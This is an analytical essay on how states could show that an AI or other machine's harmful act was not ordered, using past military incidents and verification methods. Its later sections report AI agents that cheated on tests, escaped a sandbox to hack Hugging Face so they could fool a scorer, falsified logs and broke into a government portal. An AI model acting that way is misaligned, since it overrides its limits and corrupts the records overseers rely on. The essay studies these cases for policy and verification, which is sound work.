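Each government blamed the other. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), China spoke first, about 13 hours after the collision, and said the EP-3 had suddenly veered into the fighter. About five hours later Admiral Dennis Blair, the American commander in the Pacific, said the fighter had bumped into the EP-3's wing. He pointed out that the EP-3 was about the size of an airliner and flew at half the fighter's speed. American officials later released photographs of Wang's earlier flying and a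 video of the same fighter passing within 20 feet of an American plane in January. They had formally complained about such interceptions the previous December.

The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, had a better argument, because it relied only on China's own account. In that account, the planes were flying side by side at about the same speed, 300 metres apart, when the EP-3 turned sharply. Prueher told Chinese officials that while the EP-3 covered those 300 metres, the fighter would have flown another 300 metres forward and been out of the way.

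Jim Moriarty, an American diplomat at the meeting, recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* that the Chinese diplomats looked shocked. From their expressions alone, he became convinced that they thought their own military had deceived them. The Congressional Research Service found that Jiang and his diplomats led China's response while the generals followed, but leaders can be in charge and still be misinformed. In the radar scenario, B's ministers would also depend on their own officers for an account of what happened, and those officers might have mistakes to hide.

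After two days of talks later in April, China still said that the American plane had rammed its fighter, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Sino-US negotiation on the Air-collision Incident* (2001).

The Americans found it easier to decide whether anybody had ordered the collision. Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's China analysis, told The Wire China that the White House had asked whether Beijing was testing the new president, George W. Bush. His analysts answered that one pilot's behaviour had caused it. They already had reports of the pilot, Wang, flying dangerously close to American planes, and he had once shown American crews his email address. Because Washington knew his habits, it concluded that Beijing had not planned the collision, although China had never offered Wang's recklessness as an explanation. A rival's intelligence service is unlikely to have comparable records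 of how a recently updated software agent behaves.

China's foreign and defence ministers would not take calls, and Moriarty says it took the Chinese three days to respond to the embassy. Darryl Johnson, then at the State Department, describes similar frustration in trying to reach Beijing in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). The two countries had no equivalent of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. They had only a loose 1998 arrangement for military consultations, which China chose not to use as the basis for the later talks.

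Because nobody was answering the phone, the CIA had to infer what Jiang wanted. Chinese censors were quickly deleting online calls to attack American diplomatic buildings. On 4 April, Jiang left for a long-planned tour of Latin America, which Wilder thought he would be unlikely to do if he wanted a crisis. In Chile, Jiang said that people who collide in the street normally excuse themselves. Wilder's analysts told Bush that something short of a formal apology would probably be enough.

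In the letter he signed on 11 April, *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang*, Prueher (2001) wrote that the Americans were "very sorry" for the loss of Wang and "very sorry" that their plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He accepted no blame for the collision and wrote that the full picture was still unclear. The two sides had negotiated for days over the word "very". Including it gave Beijing a phrase it could translate as an apology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Very Sorry' Proves to Be Key Phrase*.

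Chinese state media called the American letter an apology. Moody, reviewing a memoir by China's foreign minister at the time, writes that the Americans meant only that they were sorry things had turned out as they had. The Los Angeles Times (2001) interviewed a Chinese student who found the English text online and saw that it contained no clear apology. Few Chinese readers could check the English text in 2001. Anyone can now translate such a letter in seconds, so two governments would find it harder to give their publics different versions.

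The crew flew out the next day, but the dispute continued. The United States resumed its surveillance flights in May. China refused to let the EP-3 fly home, so technicians took it apart and a Russian cargo plane carried away the pieces. China asked for about $1 million in costs. The Pentagon offered $34,567, which China rejected.

People who were involved disagree about whether such a crisis would end as well now. Wilder expects it would go much worse, because trust has fallen and Chinese leaders still will not talk during a crisis. Jeremy Crandall, a technician in the detained crew, is certain that the two governments would find a way out again.

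### Mian Channu, 2022

Pakistan announced that an Indian missile had landed on its territory before India did. On 10 March 2022, a Pakistani military spokesman said that radar had detected a fast object inside India at 6.43 the previous evening and that the object had suddenly turned towards Pakistan, according to Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). The missile was an unarmed practice version of the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile. It came down near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres from the border, and destroyed a wall, according to The Wire's *India Needs to Come Clean on Accidental Firing of Missile*. Nobody was hurt.

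India acknowledged the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened, in a statement of about 75 words. It blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, expressed regret and announced an inquiry. The two armies have a hotline, but Indian officers reportedly did not use it to warn Pakistan.

Pakistan held back for those two days without an explanation from India. While the missile was in the air, Pakistani officers could not have known whether it was armed. A Pakistani official told reporters that the BrahMos could carry a nuclear warhead, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). But a single missile would be a strange way to start a war, as Petrov had thought about the five on his screen. After the crash, Pakistan could examine the wreckage to see whether the missile had carried a warhead. It could not rule out from the wreckage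 that India had deliberately fired an unarmed missile to test Pakistan's radars.

Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, notes that the missile hit neither civilians nor a military target and that Pakistan did not fire back. The two countries were also not in open conflict at the time. Had the missile landed during their four-day conflict in 2025, Pakistan would have had much more reason to think it was the first of many missiles.

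India's explanation then changed. The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, did not mention a malfunction when he addressed parliament the following week. Military officers told The Wire that this omission was a clue to the real cause. In August the air force dismissed three officers after its inquiry found they had departed from standard procedures.

The new explanation is probably better evidence for an accident than against one, because a government hiding a deliberate launch would have little to gain by replacing a technical fault, which disgraces nobody, with a story about its own officers breaking the rules. But Pakistan could have seen the change as proof that the first explanation was a lie. India could have avoided this problem by saying on 11 March that it did not yet know the cause.

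Pakistan summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad and complained of "irresponsible incidents", according to The Wire's *India Expresses Deep Regret Over Accidental Firing of Missile at Pakistan* (2022). Its military also claimed that the missile had endangered airliners, though ThePrint reports that Indian defence sources disputed the flight path. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India conducted only its own. Overall, Pakistan's response suggests that it thought India had been careless with the missile.

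The Indian government's lawyer later told a court that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. He had a reason to stress the danger, because he was defending the dismissal of one of the officers. India had not mentioned a risk of war in its March statement.

### Przewodów, 2022

On the afternoon of 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing large numbers of missiles at Ukraine, a missile killed two men in the Polish village of Przewodów, six kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Poland belongs to NATO, so a Russian attack on it could have led to war between Russia and the United States. Ukraine accused Russia, the obvious first suspect that day. Polish and NATO forces went on alert, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Duda says no signs that Nov. 15 missile landing in Poland*.

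By the next day the Polish president, Andrzej Duda, was saying the missile had very likely come from Ukraine's air defences. He said it was an S-300, according to European Pravda's *No Sign It Was Intentional Attack on Poland* (2022). This did not identify who had fired it, because both Russia and Ukraine use the Soviet-designed S-300. The missile's path was more useful, and an allied surveillance aircraft had reportedly tracked it. NATO's top commander, General Christopher Cavoli, briefed the member states on 16 November. The alliance's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, then said there was no sign of a deliberate attack and a Ukrainian air defence missile was the likely cause, according to a NATO transcript.

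After the 2022 missile explosion in Poland, NATO did not have to rely on Russia's word because it had data from its own sensors. It concluded that the missile was probably Ukrainian, although Ukraine had denied responsibility. Outsiders could more easily believe this finding because NATO governments supported Ukraine and had no wish to embarrass it or clear Russia. They do not appear to have published the radar track. Polish prosecutors confirmed the finding in September 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *2022 missile explosion in Poland*.

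Poland could also accept the answer. Ukraine had been trying to shoot down Russian missiles, and Poland had no interest in retaliating against a partner. If the track had led back to a Russian launcher, Duda would have had to decide whether Russia had aimed at Poland or had missed a target in Ukraine, and he might not have been able to tell from the track. B would be in that harder position after losing its radar data, since it could not determine from allied sensors whether anyone in A had given an order.

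### The drones over Poland, 2025

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, about 20 unarmed Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and allied aircraft shot some down, and most of the others crashed on their own, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *They came from the east* (2025). Nobody died. Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, which a member can do when it feels threatened.

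Moscow called the accusations groundless and said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland (The Washington Times, 2025). Russia's ally Belarus said that the drones had strayed and that Belarusian forces had shot some down before they reached Poland, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*.

Donald Trump said on 11 September 2025 that the Russian drone incursion into Poland "could have been a mistake". The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, answered that Poland would also have liked it to be a mistake, "But it wasn't. And we know it" (Reuters' *Poland says Russian drone attack was 'no mistake' after Trump comments* (2025)). His foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, said Polish and NATO air forces had concluded that the drones had not veered off course, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone incursion into Poland could have been a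 mistake, Trump says*.

Poland's first argument was that there were too many violations for an accident. A deputy foreign minister, Marcin Bosacki, told the UN Security Council that 19 in seven hours could not be accidental (Sydorenko, 2025). If Russia launched 400 drones that night and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of straying into Poland, about four would be expected to do so, and the chance of 19 or more would be less than one in ten million. But Ukraine jams the satellite signals that such drones steer by, and if jamming pushed a whole group off course, 19 stray drones would not be much more surprising than one. China had made the same kind of argument about the chain of errors behind the Belgrade bombing, and there too the improbability of an accident depended on whether the failures had a common cause.

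The flight paths were better evidence. These drones follow a route programmed before launch (New England Review). Jarosław Wolski, a Polish military analyst, noticed that they had flown much the same route as in earlier incursions (Euromaidan Press, *Russia programmed drones along previously used violation routes*). He believes Russia chose it to get around Ukrainian air defences and jamming. German newspapers reported that five drones had headed straight for Rzeszów airport, through which much Western military aid reaches Ukraine (bne IntelliNews, *Russian drones targeted Rzeszów airport hub, media claim*, 2025).

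If Wolski is right, someone in Russia programmed a route through Poland, and Belarus's explanation that the drones strayed is false. Russia's motive would still be unclear. Its officers might have been using Polish airspace as a detour into Ukraine. Wolski also saw the flights as a political response to Poland closing its border with Belarus, while Sikorski thought the Kremlin was testing NATO's readiness. Moscow's statement that it had not planned to hit anything in Poland could be true in all three cases, since the drones carried no explosives.

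A programmed route is unusually good evidence of intent because it is effectively a written order. An AI agent that chose its own route would leave less clear evidence. Kahn (2022) warns in *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* that it could be hard to tell whether an automated system's action was planned, especially if the state using the system doesn't understand it well.

Later events made Poland's suspicion look more reasonable. On 19 September three armed Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, which is hard to explain by jamming. Unidentified drones also closed airports in Denmark and Germany that autumn. The airport closures are weaker evidence, because blaming Russia for them relies partly on the suspicion they are supposed to support.

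Poland did not believe Russia but limited itself to shooting down drones, consulting its allies and protesting. There were no deaths to avenge, and any heavier response would have needed American support, which looked doubtful after Trump's remark. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion "reckless" whether or not it was intentional. That wording let the allies condemn Russia together without first agreeing on what it had meant to do. Trump's remark may have helped keep the crisis small, but it may also have taught Moscow that it could send drones into NATO territory with few consequences.

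### Belief and escalation

| Incident | First explanation | Main evidence | Did the other side believe it? | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | United States, within a day | Maps, photographs and an account of the errors | China did not, at least in public | China put its economy first and had few military options |
| Hainan, 2001 | China after 13 hours, the United States after 18, each blaming the other | Photographs, video and the pilot's past behaviour | China rejected the American account, but Washington judged the collision unplanned | Both wanted a way out, and the letter allowed two readings |
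| Mian Channu, 2022 | India, after two days | Wreckage and Pakistani radar | Pakistan apparently did, but thought India careless | One unarmed missile, no casualties, peacetime |
| Przewodów, 2022 | Duda and NATO, within a day | Allied tracking and wreckage | Poland reached this conclusion itself | The missile was probably a partner's |
| Poland, 2025 | Russia and Belarus, within two days | Flight paths, which suggested intent | Poland did not, and Trump was unsure | No deaths, and allies who disagreed about intent |

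Accident claims seem to have helped prevent escalation when they were believed. In 2022, Poland put forces on alert after a missile hit Przewodów but described the strike as a probable accident within a day, and Pakistan's dispute with India over a stray missile went no further than protests and inquiries. By contrast, China did not believe that the United States had bombed its Belgrade embassy by accident. The two countries took seven months to settle the compensation, and China began looking for new weapons. But the Indian missile killed nobody and the missile in Przewodów came from a friendly country, so both incidents might have ended quietly even if the explanations had been less convincing.

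Governments' disbelief of an accident claim did not alone lead to escalation. China publicly rejected the American account twice, and Poland rejected Russia's, but none of the three disputes led to fighting between the parties. The injured governments responded in ways that did not require knowing what the other side had intended, such as suspending talks, demanding money, or shooting down the next drone.

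This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five incidents were chosen from crises that stayed below war. The list therefore could not include a case in which disbelief led to war, even if such cases were common. The sample is also small. If disbelief led to war half the time, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that all three disbelieved accounts ended peacefully.

The parties were also not at war with each other in any of the five incidents, although three were side effects of other wars. None of the incidents damaged a nuclear warning system, and China had weeks to consider Pickering's explanation.

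## What could prove that a machine's act was not ordered

The US envoy Thomas Pickering could tell Beijing what each official had done wrong before the Belgrade bombing, because investigators could question them. If state A's program blinds state B's radars, A's envoy will have little to bring except the program's orders, its logs and a copy of its software. A controls nearly all of these and could have altered any of them before the envoy left.

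### Six kinds of evidence

In the radar scenario, A might offer B any of the following:

| Evidence | What it would establish | Who controls it | How someone could forge it | What secret it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission orders and rules of engagement | What A had authorised | A | Backdate a document, or give the real order by telephone | When A's forces will attack |
| Telemetry (the readings a machine sends its operators) | What the machine did, where and when | A, though B may intercept some | Edit the recording | Performance, sensors and radio links |
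| System logs | Who logged in and which commands came from people | A, and B for its own servers | Delete or rewrite entries | The layout and weak points of A's networks |
| Model version and inputs | Which software was running and what it was reacting to | A or its contractor | Supply another version, or leave out an input | The model itself and A's intelligence sources |
| A replay of the event | That the software can do this without an order | A, unless it hands over a copy | Pick settings that produce the fault | Faults that B could trigger on purpose |
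| A third party's sensor data | That the event happened and where it began | An ally, a neutral state or a company | Withhold or invent data to help a friend | How much those sensors can see |

A's written orders are the best single piece of evidence on whether it ordered the attack, but they cannot settle the question on their own. Even if A shows B a document instructing the program to leave foreign warning systems alone, someone could have telephoned a different order an hour before the attack. B would have to check the logs for traces of a later order, such as an operator logging in at an odd time or a new list of targets among the program's inputs.

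CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), which covers uncrewed ships and aircraft, separates what a rival can check from what it can't. B can see the markings on A's uncrewed ship, track its movements and compare its broadcast position with B's own radar. B can't readily tell whether the ship is steering itself, what rules govern when it opens fire, or whether a navy or a contractor is running it. Nearly all the facts that would distinguish an accident from an attack are ones B can't check. A also has a good reason to keep its rules of engagement secret. CNAS notes that a state may deliberately provoke a rival's uncrewed system to see how it reacts, and disclosing the rules would give B that information without a test.

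B's best defence against forgery is its own records. Suppose B's servers logged 10,000 hostile requests before they failed. A's logs should contain the other half of each exchange, with matching times. If A invented its logs afterwards, it would have to guess what B had recorded, so B should keep its records secret until A has handed over its own. B could also leave a sealed copy with a neutral state beforehand, so that A could not accuse B of altering its records. Comparing the two sets would expose invented logs of what the program did, but would not reveal whether A had deleted an order from genuine ones.

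Outsiders can often establish what a machine did without learning why. In October 2026 a research group called Swarmchasers reported 2,818 attempts by AI agents to get information from Amap, a Chinese map service, and linked the agents' infrastructure to the Chinese company Tencent. The researchers could not tell whether any agent had read what it found or finished its task. According to The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, Tencent answered that it had not intended the agents' behaviour, that its own Hunyuan models were not responsible, and that it had found no deliberate targeting. The public has only Tencent's own review as evidence of what the company intended.

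### Why a faulty program is harder to explain than a broken part

If a missile goes astray because of a cracked valve, state A can let state B's engineers test the valve and can replace that part in all its other missiles. Fujimoto and Benz think that AI removes this option, because the owners of an AI system often can't explain a failure or rule out another one.

They contrast this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors can take measurements. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Any trained expert could check the result. No instrument gives a comparable reading of a neural network. Researchers have methods for studying how a network works inside, but the results are not yet conclusive enough for all experts to accept.

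An AI failure may not have a single cause. A's program might attack the radar servers because of a combination of a tendency it learned in training, an unusual pattern of traffic that morning and a misleading report from another program, each of which could be harmless without the other two. A's envoy would have no faulty part to show, and B's engineers could reasonably suspect that A had made up such a complicated story.

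A replay may also fail to reproduce the behaviour. Many AI models choose partly at random among possible outputs, and the program was reacting to a live network that has since changed. Suppose that under the same conditions it attacks the servers once in 1,000 runs. If A replays the event 100 times for B's experts, there is about a 90 per cent chance that they will see nothing wrong. A would need about 3,000 replays for a 95 per cent chance of showing the fault at least once. Even then, A would have proved only that the program could have attacked by itself. An officer who knew about the fault could still have ordered the attack.

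An outsider's takeover can look just like a malfunction. If an intruder logged in to A's network, the logs may show it, unless he deleted the entries. But he could also have acted without logging in, by corrupting the data A used for training or sending the program a message that made it treat B's servers as hostile. A's engineers would then find the correct version of the program running under the correct orders, and could discover the tampering only if they had kept the training data and the message.

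A also cannot promise that the failure will not recur. Suppose its engineers repair the program and run 3,000 tests without a fault. They can then be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, provided the tests resemble real conditions. If the program handles 20,000 intrusions a year, it could still fail almost 20 times.

These difficulties are real, but Fujimoto and Benz ask for more than B may need. A can show that nobody ordered the attack without explaining how the program reached its decision, just as people can establish that an owner did not set his dog on a neighbour without knowing why it bit. A can also disconnect the program without being able to repair it, as the owner can muzzle the dog. Fujimoto and Benz also assume that the two governments have to agree on an explanation, but the United States and China never agreed on one over Belgrade or Hainan,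 and both crises ended.

Digital systems can also record far more than a human crew remembers. After the Hainan collision, one pilot was dead and the two governments contradicted each other about which plane had turned. A software agent can leave a record of every input it received and every action it took. Many language models can also leave a record of their written reasoning, and no government has ever had a comparable record of what an officer was thinking.

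Fujimoto and Benz doubt that such records can be trusted. They imagine a nuclear command system whose logs show that it exchanged the right confirmations with an ally's system, even though the model ignored them and recommended a first strike. In July 2026, AI agents actually tried to falsify the records of what they had done.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

While the AI company OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, many of the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said it had not intended this and then let outsiders investigate, so the incident is the best available test of how well anyone can prove such a claim.

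Three researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

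Some of the problems were impossible, and the agents had quickly found a way to produce the required answers without solving them. They then considered the risk that the automatic scorer would detect the cheating, although it had no such check. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The agents' written reasoning is strong evidence that nobody ordered the intrusion, because it shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. A government inventing a cover story would probably choose something simpler. It could have a language model write 70,000 false messages cheaply, but those would also have to fit the victim's evidence. Hugging Face had reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 logged events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It used a Chinese model on its own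 computers for this, because the safeguards on other companies' models could not distinguish defenders from attackers, and because the logs contained stolen credentials that it did not want to send elsewhere.

The tampering weakens the evidence less than one might expect. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, but all the examples METR found were small tests and easy to spot. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents altered some logs within their reach, but that the investigators did not see them alter the original source of the transcripts. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people rather than the scorer. However, METR could not rule out undetected tampering, and agents had gained control of some of OpenAI's own systems by 19 July, the day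 before OpenAI copied the messages.

A hostile government would have further objections. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report discloses any important removals. The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. This was a sensible safety measure, but it ruled out a replay. A would face the same conflict between safety and evidence unless it kept a working copy that outsiders could test. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

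Reading the records was a bigger problem than obtaining them. Most transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that took some time to discover. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR had no specific evidence that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed any lies.

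METR's agreed questions covered the instructions the agents had received, the closest equivalent to mission orders, although OpenAI's own report left out the exact prompt, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. For a military rival, the most serious gap is that the questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. A state that wanted a deniable weapon could train a program to attack a certain kind of server and then give it innocent instructions.

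### When a government is the victim

On 19 June 2026 another OpenAI agent, which had been researching medical spending, broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not notice the breach. According to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*, OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that its review had found no access to patient records.

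Documents released by Australia's parliament show how slowly the evidence emerged. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs, but told the Australian agency only on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public and offered "supporting evidence". Staff first saw the email a day and a half later and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness in the portal, which gave them no information about what OpenAI had intended.

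OpenAI's email was nevertheless good evidence that it meant no harm, because a spy who gets in unnoticed does not usually tell the victim. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach unacceptable and complained about the delay. If OpenAI had written in August, its account would have been more convincing without revealing any more secrets. A could likewise tell B about an unnoticed intrusion into B's networks, but this would not work if B's radar screens had already gone dark.

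Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect Washington. China would have started from a very different position.

Forlini writes that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, and said so publicly on the 21st. If the agents had broken into a Chinese military supplier instead, and events had followed the same timetable, an honest American official questioned by Beijing on 17 July might well have denied any American involvement.

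OpenAI's explanation then changed. On 21 July it said the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but the August reports said they were trying to hide their cheating, as iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out. Beijing would have heard a denial, an admission and a new motive in less than six weeks. All three could have been sincere, but Beijing still disputes the story of the Belgrade maps and would probably have doubted them.

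Beijing might also have refused to treat OpenAI as separate from the American government. Washington has similarly linked Chinese companies to their government. According to AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, three American agencies accused Chinese AI companies in September 2026 of extracting capabilities from American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", and Beijing called the accusation unfounded.

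There is some evidence that China would accept that an AI's act was an accident. In May and June, OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' website and posted more than 10,000 messages there. China's Ministry of State Security wrote about this in September. *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the ministry described the agents as crossing safety boundaries and warned that safeguards were falling behind the technology. The ministry is responsible for catching foreign spies and could easily have hinted at an American operation. But the victim was German, and China lost nothing by being fair. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published the same month, Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, warned that either government could easily mistake an unintended AI cyber action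 for a deliberate one, with little time or information to tell the difference.

Beijing would probably have found the other victims the most persuasive evidence. The same company's agents had got into websites in Germany and Australia, and into OpenAI's own systems. An American intelligence agency might attack a Chinese supplier, but it had no reason to order attacks on all of these. Beijing could have checked much of this with the victims without relying on American documents. It would also have wanted its own experts and models to read the transcripts and compare them with Chinese logs. With that much access and no wider crisis, China's leaders might have concluded privately that nobody had ordered the break-in, while still accusing the United States of recklessness in public. During a confrontation over Taiwan, they would have had to decide long before anyone had read 1,300 transcripts.

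### Preparing evidence in advance

A could make its records more convincing by setting them up before anything goes wrong. One way is a tamper-evident recorder, which uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. The recorder would work like this:

1. Whenever the program receives an input or takes an action, the recorder writes an entry that includes the fingerprint of the entry before it.
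2. Every hour, A sends B the latest fingerprint, from which B can learn practically nothing about the entries.
3. After an accident, A shows B the entries, and B recalculates the fingerprints.
4. If A has changed or removed an old entry, all the later fingerprints come out differently and do not match those B already holds.

A can prove to B that an entry belongs to the record without showing B the other entries. A arranges the entries in a tree, combining their fingerprints in pairs and then combining the results in pairs until only one fingerprint is left. For a record of a million entries, A then needs to show B only the entry itself and about 20 other fingerprints.

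Such a recorder prevents A from changing the record after the accident, but A could still enter false information beforehand or give an order by telephone. The recorder must also be inaccessible to the program, since the agents in the OpenAI case altered the logs they could access. And A might refuse to open the record. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Soviet government recovered the flight recorders and hid them for years. But B would know that A's record existed, and could draw conclusions if A kept it closed.

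Public logs of this kind already help browsers detect false website certificates, so the technique is well proven, but no two nuclear-armed states are publicly known to exchange fingerprints of their military records. Fujimoto and Benz want governments to agree beforehand on which parts of a system (the model, its code, its training data or its logs) they would open to inspection, but this too is only a proposal.

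A could also warn B before any harm is done. CNAS recommends that the United States and China agree on a way to signal that an uncrewed system is out of control, which Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, describes as a notice that a platform has "gone rogue". Similarly, ships that cannot manoeuvre have long shown two red lights, one above the other, so that others keep clear. An uncrewed ship that lost contact with its operators could switch on such lights automatically.

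An attacker could send the same signal to make B hesitate. The signal would be more credible if, by prior agreement, it gave B the right to disable or seize the vessel, because an attacker would then lose the weapon. A might not accept that, since B could examine what it seized. A also can't send the signal until it notices the problem, and OpenAI took about a week to find out what its agents had done. The signal therefore suits a drifting ship much better than a program inside a computer network.

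The United States and China have not yet tried a loss-of-control signal between them. Shugart notes that their 2014 agreement on encounters at sea appears not to cover uncrewed warships. He also reports that in scenario exercises such measures seemed likely to fail in a full-blown crisis. According to CNAS, China tends to see inspections as favouring the stronger side and wants trust to come before verification, whereas Western governments usually hope that verification will build trust.

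Outside investigation has been seriously tried at least once, at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already been urging AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* says Australia's government has accepted recommendations for compulsory reporting and independent evaluation of models, and plans to put them into law next year. But these measures are for companies. India refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation of the BrahMos launch, and a government racing its rivals in AI has even more to hide. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 might one day carry evidence that a machine's act was not ordered,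 though Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Unlike METR's team, a team investigating for two nuclear-armed states would need B to choose some of its members and some of the software they used. It would also need the right to examine training as well as the event itself, and A could not have the final say over what the team published. A might accept these terms more readily before an accident, when it could as easily be the victim. Even with these terms, the work would be slow, since METR's team had a cooperative company and still returned twice for more data.

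## How competition affects the willingness to share information

After an accident with military AI, a government can share four kinds of information: that the accident happened, why it happened, how to prevent another, and what its systems can do. A government competing with a rival mostly wants to keep its systems' capabilities secret. Competition would discourage sharing much less if the government could disclose the other three kinds separately, but one message often reveals all four.

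Suppose A tells B that its program traced an intrusion to B's radar servers in four seconds and disabled them. A explains that a faulty update had deleted B's warning network from the list of addresses the program must leave alone, and that A has now restored the list and switched off all 300 copies of the program. A has admitted and explained the accident and described a safeguard that B could adopt. But A has also revealed how fast the program works, how many copies A runs, and that A has mapped B's warning network well enough to list its addresses, which B's generals could easily interpret as a list of targets.

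A could leave most of this out and say only that one of its programs disrupted the servers, that nobody ordered the disruption, and that it has stopped. That would reveal very little, but B has the most reason to doubt a denial without supporting details.

Sharing methods of prevention can reveal capabilities, even though the methods look safer to share because they are general. In June 2026 the White House ordered a benchmark to decide which AI models have cyber capabilities that need government review. The benchmark is secret, because its thresholds could reveal what American cyber forces can do, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Officials also reportedly told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. A good test also has military value, since an army that can measure how often its targeting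 software fails can field that software sooner.

### Enough to convince, little enough to be safe

Arms control negotiators have long had a similar problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model an agreement between a state that might secretly arm and a state that wants to check whether it has. Monitoring must be thorough enough to catch cheating (the transparency requirement), but it must reveal so little else that the monitoring state would not do better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned (the security requirement). If the least monitoring that would convince one side is more than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both would be better off with one.

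Without the second requirement, the two states would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitoring state could demand perfect access and detect any cheating at once, so it would be no worse off militarily than with no agreement, and both states would save the cost of an arms race. The obstacle in the model is that inspectors see too much, and mistrust alone therefore can't explain why arms control is rare.

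The more a state suspects that a reported accident was a deliberate attack, the more thorough a search it needs before it will stand down. Suppose state A reports an accident and lets state B's inspectors search its records for an order to attack. B will stand down if it puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 10 per cent or less. If B began at 40 per cent and the search finds nothing, its estimate falls to 10 per cent only if the search had at least an 83 per cent chance of finding an order that existed. If B began at 20 per cent, a 56 per cent chance is enough.

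Now suppose that any search with more than a 70 per cent chance of success would also reveal to B how to get through A's defences. A can then satisfy B in the second case but not in the first. Competition can make this worse by raising B's initial suspicion and by making A's secrets more valuable. If A would allow no search with more than a 50 per cent chance of success, it could not satisfy B in either case.

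Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow him. The United States concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003. Fear of spying was probably not Saddam's only motive, since he also wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. But the case shows that a state can refuse to open up even when it has nothing to hide on the question at issue. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they would reveal how weak its forces were, and a report on an AI failure could expose weakness in the same way.

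Coe and Vaynman argue that the two requirements conflict most when the thing to be checked is small, looks like civilian equipment and sits next to other secrets. For this reason, they expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. A's program is close to the worst case, because anyone who read the log to check whether an officer gave an order would also learn how A's network is laid out.

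An accident report has some advantages over an arms control inspection. It concerns one event, so A might need to open only a few hours of records, and A can use techniques such as the fingerprint tree to prove that one entry is genuine without showing the rest. B may also have enough evidence of its own, as NATO did when it worked out whose missile had hit Przewodów without Russia's help. Coe and Vaynman similarly find that states can agree on limits without inspections when each can watch the other well enough from outside, as with the large warships of the interwar period. But A cannot take a secret back once B has it, whereas a state under inspection can at least refuse further inspections.

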